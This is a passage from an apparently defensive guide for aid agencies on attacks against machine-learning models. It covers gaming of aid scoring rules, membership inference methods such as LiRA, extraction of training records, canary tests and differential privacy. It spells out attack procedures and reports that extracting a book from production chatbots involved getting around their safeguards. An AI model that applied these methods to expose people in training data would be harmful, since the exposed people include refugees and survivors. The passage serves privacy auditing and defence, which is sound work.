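In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to participants whose phone use looked like that of, say, a high earner. The researchers assigned the standard or robust rule at random. They also decided at random whether participants saw the formula, along with a calculator that showed what each change would earn. Payments ranged from 50 to 1,000 shillings, according to the online appendix by Björkegren and colleagues (2026). The table gives the typical gap (root mean squared error) between what the rule paid and what an accurate rule would have paid, averaged over several target characteristics:

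| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

As with adversarial training, the robust rule was slightly worse when nobody tried to game it. With the formula disclosed, its error was 11% lower than the standard rule's. This difference was statistically significant, though not for the income target alone. Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, while replacing the secret standard rule with a disclosed robust one raised error by 9.3%. An agency that has to explain its decisions would therefore lose less accuracy if it switched to a robust rule when it disclosed the formula.

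These results are encouraging, but phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in participants' incomes, the rewards were small, and each challenge lasted a week. A family with months of aid at stake has more reason to change its habits and more time to learn how. An agency would have to estimate *c* under conditions like its own. The researchers also tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to incentives. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

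Agencies could try to counter gaming by retraining the model on new data. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, the retrained model performed nearly as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. Each round would also bring more wrong decisions about real families.

A programme that pays people for looking poor can also discourage behaviour they depend on. In Nairobi, making more calls was a sign of higher income, so a similar rule for aid would reward people for calling less. In a conflict or disaster, families need their phones to find relatives and get help. An agency should leave such behaviour out of the rule even if it predicts poverty well.

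### Where an aid agency should put its effort

The first step should be to **reduce how much depends on any one prediction**, because this limits the harm from every kind of attack and from ordinary errors. Suppose a programme pays $60 to anyone who scores below 50. Someone at 51 can gain the full $60 by lowering their score two points. If the payment instead falls steadily from $60 at a score of 40 to nothing at 60, they gain only $6 from the same change, but an honest applicant at 49 gets $33 instead of $60. For a face matcher, the equivalent is to let a match delay a registration pending human review, but never cancel it.

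The next defence is to require a **second kind of evidence**. If a disguise gets past the face matcher in 20% of attempts and an independent check misses 5% of duplicates, both fail in only 1% of attempts. Two matchers built on the same public model are not independent, because one adversarial photograph may fool both. Fingerprints would be more independent, but they add another biometric that the agency could lose. Asking a question about the household in person and checking the answer against the existing record may give enough evidence without storing anything new.

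**Human checks** work best on changes that people can see, such as heavy make-up or a patch. They do little if staff review only the pairs that the matcher flags, because a successful disguise prevents the matcher from flagging the pair. Staff therefore need to look at applicants as they register and review a random sample of unflagged records.

Hardening the model is most useful if applicants upload their own photographs and the agency cannot require photographs taken under supervision. The agency can then ask vendors to report robust accuracy under an adaptive attack and to state the value of *r*. Before switching to a hardened matcher, it should compare both matchers' error rates for honest applicants in each group they will serve, and keep the old one if the new errors would deprive more families of food than the attacks would.

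## Measuring whether a model reveals who was in its training data

Adversarial training can make a model leak more information about its training data, so an agency that uses it should also measure that leakage. The usual test is membership inference, in which the tester acts as an attacker and tries to determine whether a person's record was in the training data. Related attacks try to infer a missing detail of a record or a fact about a whole group.

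### Traces of training in a model's answers

As a model trains, its loss usually falls on new records as well as on its training records, because it learns patterns that hold beyond its training data, but the loss on new records seldom falls as far. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 that got 99.94% of their training images right and 93.63% of new ones. The models were also much less confident about new images, on which their average loss was 0.2272, 71 times the 0.0032 on training images.

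The difference is larger for some records than others. If a household resembles hundreds of others in the data, the model predicts it about equally well with or without its record. If no other household is like it, the model may predict it well only after training on it. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested this by adding 1,000 unusual images at a time to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Images from a slightly different source were easier to identify as members than ordinary ones, and images with random wrong labels were much easier.

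The simplest attack guesses that a record is a member whenever the model's loss on it is below a fixed threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced a more elaborate attack. The attacker trains several imitations of the target, called shadow models, on similar data. The attacker then collects each shadow model's predictions for its own training records, labelled "in", and for an equal number of other records, labelled "out". The attacker trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of prediction apart and applies it to the target's predictions. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) found that a simple threshold came close to this attack's accuracy. Neither method adjusts for how easy a record is to predict, so both can mistake an easy record for one the model was trained on.

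### Comparing models trained with and without a record

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), from Carlini and colleagues, makes that adjustment. It works as follows:

1. Collect records from the same population as the target's training data.
2. Train many shadow models, now usually called reference models, on random halves of the collection, so that each record is in the training data of half the models.
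3. Take one record and note the confidence *p* that each reference model gives to the correct answer. Convert it to a score *s* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because scores on this scale roughly follow a bell curve.
4. Fit one bell curve, *g*ᵢₙ, to the scores from models that trained on the record, and another, *g*ₒᵤₜ, to the scores from models that did not.
5. Query the target with the record, convert its confidence to a score, and compute Λ = *g*ᵢₙ(*s*) / *g*ₒᵤₜ(*s*).
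6. Guess "member" if Λ is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the target is 98% confident about two records, which gives *s* ≈ 3.9 for both. For the first, an unusual record, models that trained on it average a score of 4, models that did not average 1, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Λ is then about 65, which is strong evidence of membership. For the second, an ordinary record, the averages are 4 and 3.8, so Λ is about 1 and the same 98% confidence is no evidence either way.

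An attacker may want to train the reference models before having the record. An offline version of LiRA allows this by using only models that did not train on the record and measuring how unlikely the target's score would be for a non-member. With the same number of reference models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version found at most 20% fewer members than the full attack.

Training the reference models takes most of the time. Jebreel and Sánchez needed about 7 minutes to train one CIFAR-10 classifier and 29 hours to train 256. LiRA works much less well with few reference models. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) reports that, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, LiRA found 2.83% of members with 254 reference models and 0.76% with four.

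Several later attacks need less computation. RMIA compares the record with many others from the same population to help show whether the target's confidence is unusual. According to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), RMIA detects members about as well as LiRA with only one to four reference models. LiRA does little better than guessing when it has two. Attack R sets a separate threshold for each record using models that did not train on it, but with 100 models it cannot be set to a false-positive rate below 1%. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) describes attacks that estimate how the target's parameters might have varied, instead of training many models to find out. None of these attacks has yet made testing routine, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still describes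 retraining as the main obstacle to regular audits.

An outsider also has to guess how the agency trained its model. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked just as well when the attacker's data did not overlap with the target's, and that a slightly wrong guess about the model's design weakened the attack only a little. *ImpMIA* (2025) tested an attacker who knew nothing about the training method, the data's source or the share of members. When the test allowed no false positives, LiRA identified 0.17% of CIFAR-10 members and RMIA identified 0.01%. A former employee or a government partner would know much more than this attacker did.

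### Why false positives matter more than accuracy

Researchers used to report how often an attack guessed correctly on equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues showed how misleading this can be. They measured accuracy and also the true-positive rate, which is the share of members the attack finds, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one non-member in 1,000. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

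| Attack | Accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with a classifier | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The fixed-threshold attack gets its accuracy from identifying non-members. It correctly classified all of the 1% of images with the highest loss as non-members. Among the 1% with the lowest loss, where membership should be most certain, it was right only 48% of the time.

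False positives matter even more when members are rare. Suppose an armed group has a list of 100,000 people in a province, and 2,000 of them are in the training data of a model built for a programme for former soldiers. An attack that finds 5% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 100 members and 98 others. Being flagged raises a person's probability of being a member from 2% to just over 50%. An attack that finds 60% of members at a 50% false-positive rate flags 1,200 members and 49,000 others, which raises the probability only to 2.4%. On a balanced test, however, the second attack would be right 55% of the time and the first only 52%.

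If π is the share of members among the candidates, the share of flagged people who are members, or precision, is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Being flagged multiplies a person's odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is 50 for the first attack and 1.2 for the second.

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that researchers have exaggerated LiRA's success by attacking models that are too confident about their training data. They retrained their classifiers with standard methods against overfitting, such as altering the training images at random, and then also started from a model pretrained on other images. The attacker had to set the threshold from reference models, aiming for 0.1% false positives:

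| Training | Accuracy on new images | Members found | Precision if 1% of candidates are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.63% | 10.2% | 51% |
| With more protection against overfitting | 94.09% | 2.8% | 22% |
| Also starting from a pretrained model | 97.00% | 0.6% | 5% |

Better training therefore improved both accuracy and privacy. Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that models fit for sensitive work tend to be the hardest to attack, and that the attacks' low precision lets people plausibly deny being members. The first conclusion is encouraging, but they name scarce and unbalanced data as exceptions, and data from a household survey in a conflict is often both. Deniability also protects people less against an armed group than in court. A group willing to kill on a 50% suspicion would endanger the 98 people it wrongly flagged as well as the 100 members.

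### Large language models

Training even one large language model is expensive, so early researchers mostly used attacks that need no reference models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies, including *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), in which such attacks barely beat guessing under controlled conditions.

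Other studies had reported much more successful attacks, with an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. But these studies took their non-members from text published after the model's training data ended. Newer text mentions different events and uses different words, so an attack could separate the two sets by date without detecting membership. An agency would repeat the mistake if it trained a model on case files from 2024 and used files from 2026 as non-members, because the name of a newly opened camp might be enough to tell the two sets apart.

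Hayes and colleagues tested whether a strong attack would do better. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and one billion parameters, on random halves of a collection of web text, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack. When models were trained for one pass on the usual amount of text for their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not always more vulnerable, as the highest AUC came from a model with 85 million parameters and the largest model scored 0.553. When all sizes were trained on the same amount of text, however, larger models leaked more.

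Training text was easier to identify when a model was trained on it more than once. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through its data, but 0.744 after two passes through half as much. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Longer passages and text used late in training were also easier to identify.

Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were. But half of the passages in the pool were training data, and if only 2% had been, the same threshold would give a precision of about 5%. Even when a passage was in the training data, an attacker could not necessarily get the model to reproduce it easily, so extraction needs a separate test.

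These models are small by current standards, so the figures may not hold for a commercial chatbot. An agency that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand case files will probably make several passes through them, as in the runs that leaked most. Starting from a pretrained model may offset some of the leakage, as it did with images, so the agency has to test its own model to measure how much it leaks.

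### Several models trained on the same people

An agency may use one register to train a face matcher, an age estimator and a model that predicts who will need medical help. Testing each model separately underestimates the risk, because an attacker can query all three about the same person and combine the answers. If each answer multiplies the odds that the person's data was used in training by 3, and the answers are independent given membership status, together they multiply the odds by 27.

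Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, tested this on a public set of more than 23,000 face photographs. They trained separate models to predict age, gender and race, and built an attack that uses the outputs of all three. The combined attack was right 86.9% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the best attack on a single model. In another test, the AUC rose from 0.656 with three models to 0.782 with six.

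An attacker gains more from querying an additional model when its task is very different from the target model's, because the two models memorise different things about the same people. On a set of celebrity photographs, also querying a model that detects big noses raised the AUC of an attack on a gender classifier by 0.158, while adding a model that detects hats raised it by only 0.017.

The accuracy figures again look more alarming than they would if members were rare among the candidates. The combined attack found 97.2% of members in the first test, but its precision was 80.6% on a balanced test, so it also flagged about 23% of non-members. If 2% of the candidates were members, only about 8% of the people it flagged would be members. That is still roughly twice the figure for the best single-model attack, so the agency should consider every model trained on a dataset when deciding whether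 to release another.

### Missing details and facts about groups

In attribute inference, an attacker who knows most of a record uses the model to fill in the rest. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) classes this attack as stronger than membership inference because the attacker recovers part of a training record. Suppose the attacker knows everything in a woman's record except whether it lists her as a survivor of violence. The attacker can complete the record both ways, run the membership test on each version and choose the one with the higher Λ.

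If most women who fled a certain town are survivors of violence, an attacker could use a model to guess correctly that one of them is a survivor, even if the model was trained without her record. A correct guess therefore doesn't prove that the model leaked her record. A tester should run the attack on models trained with her record and on models trained without it, because only the difference in success comes from including her. The guess can hurt her either way, so a humanitarian agency also needs to ask whether the model should predict anything so sensitive.

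Property inference reveals a fact about the training data as a whole. Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier, trained on logs from Bitcoin software, that could reveal whether the machines that produced the logs had been patched against two well-known processor flaws. To learn the ethnic make-up of a camp, an attacker could train some models on samples in which 10% of households belong to a minority and others on samples in which 40% do, then check which group of models the agency's model resembles more.

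A model can reveal facts about a whole group in its training data, and these can endanger people who never gave the agency any data. An armed group might raid a camp after learning that few of its households include an adult man, or cut off its supplies after learning which ethnicity most residents belong to. Membership tests don't detect this kind of leak, and differential privacy does little to prevent it, because it limits the influence of one person's record and not of a thousand similar ones. An agency can sample equal numbers from each camp and group, so that the training data no longer reflect their true shares, and leave out any location field the model doesn't need. It should also query the finished model with households that are identical except for their camp. If the answers differ, anyone who can query the model can learn how it rates each camp without mounting an attack.

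### Running an audit

To audit a poverty scorer like Togo's, trained on about 9,000 surveyed households, the tester needs members and non-members from the same survey, collected in the same places and months. Otherwise the audit will repeat the date mistake made with language models. The easiest way is to train every reference model on a random half of the survey. Each model can then serve as the target in turn, with the others as its reference models, as in the tests by Jebreel and Sánchez. Pooling results over many targets makes them steadier, which matters for a small survey because one model leaves out only about 4,500 households, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% is only four or five of them. The tester should also run the attack on the finished model, using households held back from its training as non-members.

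If a model trains in a minute, the agency can train 256 reference models in a little over four hours. Carlini and colleagues found little benefit beyond 64. With fewer than 64, they got better results by estimating one spread for all records instead of one for each. For a model that takes days to train, the agency can use RMIA with a few reference models and treat the result as a lower estimate of the risk. The tester doesn't need a separate attack that reads the parameters, since Jebreel and Sánchez cite evidence that attacks using only the outputs do nearly as well.

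As a quick check between audits, staff can divide the loss on new records by the loss on training records. Across 41 set-ups, Jebreel and Sánchez found that models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. But the ratio is based on averages, so a few households can still be easy to identify even when it is low.

Unusual households need the most attention because what makes them unusual is often what puts them at risk, such as a rare disability, a minority language or a child living without adults. The tester should keep them in the audit and report results by group. Suppose the attack finds 45 of 9,000 members, or 0.5%, but 30 of those 45 belong to a minority with only 60 households in the data. The attack has then exposed half of that minority, which readers couldn't tell from the overall rate.

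A single run is not enough to say which people are most exposed. When Jebreel and Sánchez repeated LiRA 12 times with different random numbers, only 7.6% of the images flagged in any run were flagged in all of them. Rankings by Λ were more stable, with two runs sharing an average of 330 of the 500 images in the top 1%. The tester should repeat the audit and look at the top 5% or 10% of each ranking, not just the records above a strict threshold.

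Deleting the exposed records has the same drawback as deleting outliers in a search for forgeries, and the next most unusual records might then stand out. The agency can first try making rare values less specific (for example, recording a household of 14 as "10 or more"), removing fields that add little accuracy, or training with fewer passes through the data. It then has to repeat the audit. The acceptable true-positive rate depends on the dataset. Exposing 45 households in a survey of mobile-phone use may be tolerable if membership says little about them, but exposing 45 people in a register of torture survivors is not.

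The tester should use the agency's own copies of the records, because a photograph supplied by somebody else could mislead the audit. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, showed that changes too small to see can make a photograph the model never trained on look like part of its training data.

The audit also produces sensitive material, including a ranked list of the people who are easiest to identify and dozens of reference models trained on their records. Staff should run it on an isolated computer, keep the group totals, and delete the list and the models once they have acted on the results.

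## Testing whether training records can be recovered

An armed group can use membership inference to learn that a woman's case file was in a model's training data. If the group can also make the model reproduce the file, it learns where she lives and whom she has accused. To test for this, an agency can plant invented secrets in the training data and look for them in the model's output, or give the model the start of a real record and check whether it produces the rest. It is difficult to show that the model memorised the text and did not just predict it from general patterns.

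Researchers say a model has memorised a record if its parameters hold information about that particular record. Extraction means recovering the record from the model. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that extraction is an imperfect measure of memorisation because it can miss memorised records. A failed attempt may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompts. Model inversion, an older attack, gives the attacker something less specific than a record, such as a typical face.

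### Model inversion and typical faces

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart described the best-known form of model inversion in 2015. It uses a classifier's confidence scores. If each class in a face classifier is one person, the attacker can start with a blank image *x* and change its pixels to raise the confidence for person *k*:

maximise over *x*: log *p*ₖ(*x*)

This is much like computing an adversarial example without a perturbation limit. The image gradually takes on the features that the classifier uses to recognise that person. If the class is broader, such as "needs medical help", the image blends many people and may look like none of them.

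In another version, a form of attribute inference, the attacker tries each possible value for a detail missing from a patient's record and keeps the one that best fits the model's prediction for that patient. Critics replied that a correct guess may come from a general pattern the model has learned rather than from a leak. If the model has learned that people who need a low dose of a drug usually carry a certain gene, anyone can use it to guess that a patient on a low dose carries the gene, even if that patient's record was never in the training data. To tell which it is, the tester again needs to compare models trained with and without the patient's record.

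That comparison doesn't work for a classifier with one class per person, because removing someone's photographs also removes their class. Such a classifier has to learn each face to identify people, so an agency should assume that its outputs reveal something about the faces. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct data from stored biometric templates, text embeddings or the updates sent in federated learning, but these risks need separate tests.

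### Planted secrets and the exposure score

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the usual test for language models. The tester adds canaries to the training data, which are invented sentences that each contain a random secret. After training, the tester has the model score every possible value of the secret and notes how highly it ranks the real one. The exposure score is

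exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the real value)

Suppose the secret is a four-digit code, which has 10,000 possible values, and the model ranks the real code fifth. Exposure is 13.29 − 2.32 = 10.97. An attacker who tries codes in the model's order finds the right one on the fifth guess, compared with about 5,000 on average without the model. If the model did not train on the canary, every rank is equally likely. Half of these canaries score 1 or more, and only about one in 1,000 scores 10 or more.

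Carlini and colleagues trained a small model, with about 600,000 parameters, on 5 MB of financial news and a sentence containing a random nine-digit number. The model ranked the real number first out of a billion possibilities, which gives the maximum exposure of about 30. They then trained many such models and tried to extract the numbers. They used an estimate of exposure that can slightly exceed the true maximum. Extraction always worked when the estimate was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

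They also tried to extract real credit card and social security numbers that employees of Enron, a collapsed US energy company, had typed into their emails. The researchers trained a separate model on each sender's emails and extracted three of the ten numbers they tested. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, did much better. Its training data contained about a billion word sequences, and even a canary that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. A set of a few thousand case files is closer in size to one Enron employee's emails than to Smart Compose's training data.

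The highest possible exposure depends on how many values the secret could have. Carlini and colleagues suggest that revealing one of a few dozen possible values may be less worrying than revealing one of a vast number. For an aid agency, the two can be equally harmful. If a woman is hiding in one of 40 known shelters, the exposure of her location cannot exceed 5.3, but she is in danger if the model ranks the right shelter first.

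### How a canary's design changes the result

Canary tests are easy to get wrong because a model can learn to copy a secret from the question instead of memorising it. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 10,003 examples of questions from bank customers. Some were canaries whose correct answer included a four-digit code. When the training question also contained the code, the model learned to copy it, and median exposure was below 1.2 even after 64 appearances when the researchers tested the model with the code hidden. When they blanked out the code in the training question, the model had to memorise it, and median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances.

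The same case files could produce either result, depending on the training task. If an agency fine-tunes an assistant to answer questions about a passage in its input, any name in the answer is also in the passage, and the model mostly learns to copy. If the agency trains the model on the files' own text, the model has to predict each name from the words before it and will probably memorise more. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes models memorising personal data that appeared only in their inputs and was irrelevant to the task, so supplying the passage does not guarantee safety.

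Timing matters too. Schwarzschild and colleagues had 64 canaries appear eight times each, always within the same fifth of training. The table gives median exposure for two ways of setting the learning rate, which is the size of each training step:

| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling over time | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

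With a constant learning rate, the model has less time to forget canaries added late in training. If the rate falls during training, however, late canaries probably leave less trace because the updates have become so small. An agency that added its canaries at the end of such a run could therefore miss most of the memorisation.

A canary's exposure also depends on how often the other canaries appear. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the canaries appeared four times, but reached the maximum when some of the others appeared more often. In a real set of case files, some people appear once and others dozens of times, so the number of times each canary appears should vary similarly.

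### Completing real records

Canaries show whether a model memorises invented secrets. To test whether it has memorised real text, researchers usually take 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50 and count a success if it produces the other 50 exactly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, depending on the model, the data and the method.

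A model can reproduce a text exactly without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a case where ChatGPT exactly reproduced prose that was not in its training data. The paper recommends a matched comparison, in which the tester measures how likely the model is to produce training passages and similar passages from outside the training data. If the model completes "The applicant was informed of her rights" as well in the outside passages as in the training passages, it has learned a stock phrase.

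*TRAP* (2026) applies this idea to personal details. It scores only the sensitive words, such as a name or diagnosis, and removes the source document from the input so that the model cannot copy the answers from it. It also trains a separate model on each half of the data and uses each model as the other's reference. Suppose one model correctly completes 30% of the diagnoses in a group of files it was trained on, and the other model correctly completes 28% of the same diagnoses. Most of the correct answers then come from general patterns, and memorisation accounts for about two percentage points.

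Memorisation increases with model size, repetition in the training data and prompt length. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested two sizes of a medical model on clinical guidelines from its training data. The 7-billion-parameter version reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens in 10.48% of tests, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in 21.78%. A longer prompt can help the model recall a record, but it can also contain more clues to the answer, so the tester should give the model and its reference the same prompt.

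*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research which found that, within groups of similar languages, models tend to memorise more text in those with less training data. An audit only in English could therefore miss leaks from files in a minority language.

### What researchers have extracted

In 2021 researchers extracted hundreds of exact passages from a language model's training data, some of them rare and sensitive. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* explains that they had the model generate text, then looked for passages to which it assigned a much higher probability than a reference model did. The attacker doesn't need any part of a record to begin. This is a membership test on the model's own output, and Wang and Luan note that extraction can be reduced to membership inference in this way.

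By 2023, simple repetitive prompts could make early versions of ChatGPT produce training text. That year, researchers also extracted near-copies of training photographs from image generators by generating many images from the same caption and looking for ones that were almost identical. Most of the photographs they recovered had appeared many times in the training data.

Recent work has concentrated on books because of copyright lawsuits. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Most models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some completely, and could reproduce almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book from its opening words.

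Commercial products also have safeguards against copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. These are the largest shares of the same *Harry Potter* book that they extracted in a single run:

| Model | Share extracted | Needed to get around safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
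| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the results can't be used to rank them. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. These models are now old, and their successors need separate tests. The results are still a good reason not to rely on a vendor's safeguards to keep memorised text secret. They are weak evidence of how easily someone could extract a case file, because a famous book is quoted widely on the web, while a case file may appear in the training data only once.

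### Health records and rare patients

Tests on health records are closer to an aid agency's situation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models on records from 10,000 hospital patients to help diagnose disease. The models reproduced 3,192 instances of protected health information, the US legal category for details such as names and record numbers. One record can contain several instances, so this is not a count of patients. The researchers also read 200 outputs and found other potentially sensitive facts, including diagnoses and family relationships, in 98 of them. The study is the strongest evidence against fine-tuning a model on case files without testing it for leaks.

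A match can also be harmless. The same researchers examined 400 passages that another model had memorised from clinical guidelines and found the same disclaimer 192 times. A tester who counts matches without reading them can therefore greatly overestimate the harm.

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) examined a model trained on medical codes. They removed from a patient's record every code directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, then checked whether the model still predicted the diagnosis. Given only basic facts such as the patient's age, the model predicted infectious diseases little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.548. With the first 50 codes of the record, the AUC rose to 0.742.

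Much of that improvement may come from sound medical inference rather than memorisation. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, as a doctor might. It also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its runs for a 48-year-old whose record mentioned little except falls, which the researchers flagged as possible memorisation. To investigate such cases, they changed the patient's age and ran the model again, on the theory that a memorised answer depends on details that identify the person. But the answer will also change if the model has learned that the disease is more common at some ages. Retraining the model without the patient's record would be a better test, though it takes much longer.

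Another test covered patients with a diagnosis or procedure that appeared only once in the training data. Two cases raised concern, but in both the rare diagnosis itself pointed to the sensitive condition. In one, the rare diagnosis was dependence on sedatives, which is a form of substance abuse. The test therefore gives no clear evidence that a rare diagnosis exposes a patient's other conditions, at least in this model.

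Membership inference is more concerning. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, found that it worked almost perfectly on some patients even when its average success was close to guessing. In one set of emergency-department records, patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole set. They leave open whether other attacks have the same pattern. Until that is known, an agency should test its rarest cases separately.

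### What each defence leaves open

Removing duplicates reduces memorisation and takes little effort, but a program that looks for identical text will miss most of the repetition in case files. The same woman's story may appear in an intake form, a referral letter and ten visit notes, each worded differently. Staff would have to group the files by person and limit how many from each group go into the training data. A model can memorise even a single copy if it trains on it several times, as happened with the nine-digit number.

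Removing names and numbers from training data eliminates the most obvious secrets but misses others, because people misspell names and write numbers in unexpected ways. Carlini and colleagues tried to find secrets automatically by training two models on different parts of the data and removing sentences on which the models disagreed, but some secrets remained.

The remaining facts can also identify someone when combined. Suppose a settlement has 5,000 adults, of whom 2% are teachers, 5% come from a certain town and 3% use a wheelchair. If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of people who match all three is 0.15, so a file that mentions all three probably fits only one person. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* makes the same point about rare combinations of medicines, and adds that a model trained on records without names can still reproduce them.

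Making fewer passes through the training data gives only limited protection against memorisation. In a test on a small part of the financial news, Carlini and colleagues measured an exposure of 3 after one pass and 8 after three. In another test, exposure peaked when the model performed best on new text, so stopping training then would not have prevented memorisation. Two standard methods for reducing overfitting had no measurable effect on memorisation.

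Output filters block answers that match the training data or contain listed names. They can stop exact copying, but a model can still reveal the same information in other words. If a file reads "staying with her sister in Block C", a filter that looks for this phrase won't catch "she has moved in with a relative near the clinic". When Li and colleagues added measures that allow for changes in wording, they found up to twice as many possible cases of memorisation, but looser matching also blocks more harmless answers. If a filter blocks only genuine passages, an attacker can use it to confirm that a passage is in the files.

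### A test plan for the case-file assistant

The assistant described earlier retrieves files when a caseworker asks a question, so it doesn't need to have trained on them. If the agency only wants to teach it a format or tone, it can use fictional files. If it still wants to fine-tune on real ones, it should first train a test model:

1. Write 128 fictional case files in the usual style and languages. Give each person a random four-digit code and a sensitive story, with details such as the settlement and the attacker drawn at random from lists.
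2. Add 64 of these files to the training data and keep the other 64 as controls. Repeat the planted files as often as real people recur, and spread them throughout training.
3. Train with exactly the settings planned for release.
4. Turn retrieval off. Ask about each person, first with only a name and then with the whole file up to the secret. Compute the exposure of each code, and have someone who doesn't know which files are controls look for the stories in any wording.
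5. Turn retrieval on, but change the codes in the retrieved files. If the model gives the old code, it is recalling it from training.
6. Split the real files in half by person and train a model on each half. With retrieval off, compare how often the two models complete names, places and incidents correctly, and report rare cases separately.
7. Let people who know the files try to extract secrets in their own way for several days.

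The agency should set its limits before anyone sees the results:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The model gives a planted code that was not in its input | Stop |
| It reveals planted stories more often than it guesses those of the controls | Stop |
| Any planted code has an exposure of 10 or more | Stop, then repeat with new codes |
| It gives a real person's secret, and the model trained without that person's files does not | Stop |

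The exposure limit takes chance into account. If the model has memorised none of 64 codes, the probability that at least one reaches an exposure of 10 is about 6%. The probability of this happening in two separate runs is about 0.3%, so a second failure is strong evidence of memorisation. The limit works only for the codes, so for a secret with few possible values, such as one of 40 shelters, the tester should check whether the model ranks the right value first more often for planted files than for controls.

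Even if the model reveals none of the 64 planted secrets, the true disclosure rate could be as high as about 5%, or some 230 people in 5,000 files. The agency should therefore not give outsiders access to the assistant, even if the model passes this test.

If the model fails, the agency has to train it again, because deleting the exposed files is not enough. It can try different settings, since Carlini and colleagues found that models with nearly the same accuracy can memorise very different amounts. In their tests, only differential privacy eliminated memorisation, and it made the model somewhat less accurate. If the retrained model fails too, the agency should release the assistant without fine-tuning it on case files.

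## Training with differential privacy

An audit can reveal that a model leaks, but it can't prove that a model is safe, because somebody may find a better attack. Differential privacy adds random noise to provably limit what an attacker can learn from one person's data, whether or not the attack is already known. The noise makes the results less accurate, so an agency has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

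### The guarantee in terms of odds

Take two datasets, *d* and *d′*, that are identical except that only one of them contains a certain woman's record. A training method A that adds noise can produce many different models from the same data. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and every set *O* of possible models,

P(A(*d*) ∈ *O*) ≤ e^ε × P(A(*d′*) ∈ *O*) + δ

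Her record can therefore change the probability of any result only by a limited amount. When δ is zero, Bayes' rule turns this into a limit on what an attacker can conclude:

odds that her record was used, after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

An attacker who is 10% sure starts with odds of 1 to 9.

| ε | Odds can grow by a factor of | A 10% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% |
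| 0.5 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 4 | 55 | 86% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% |

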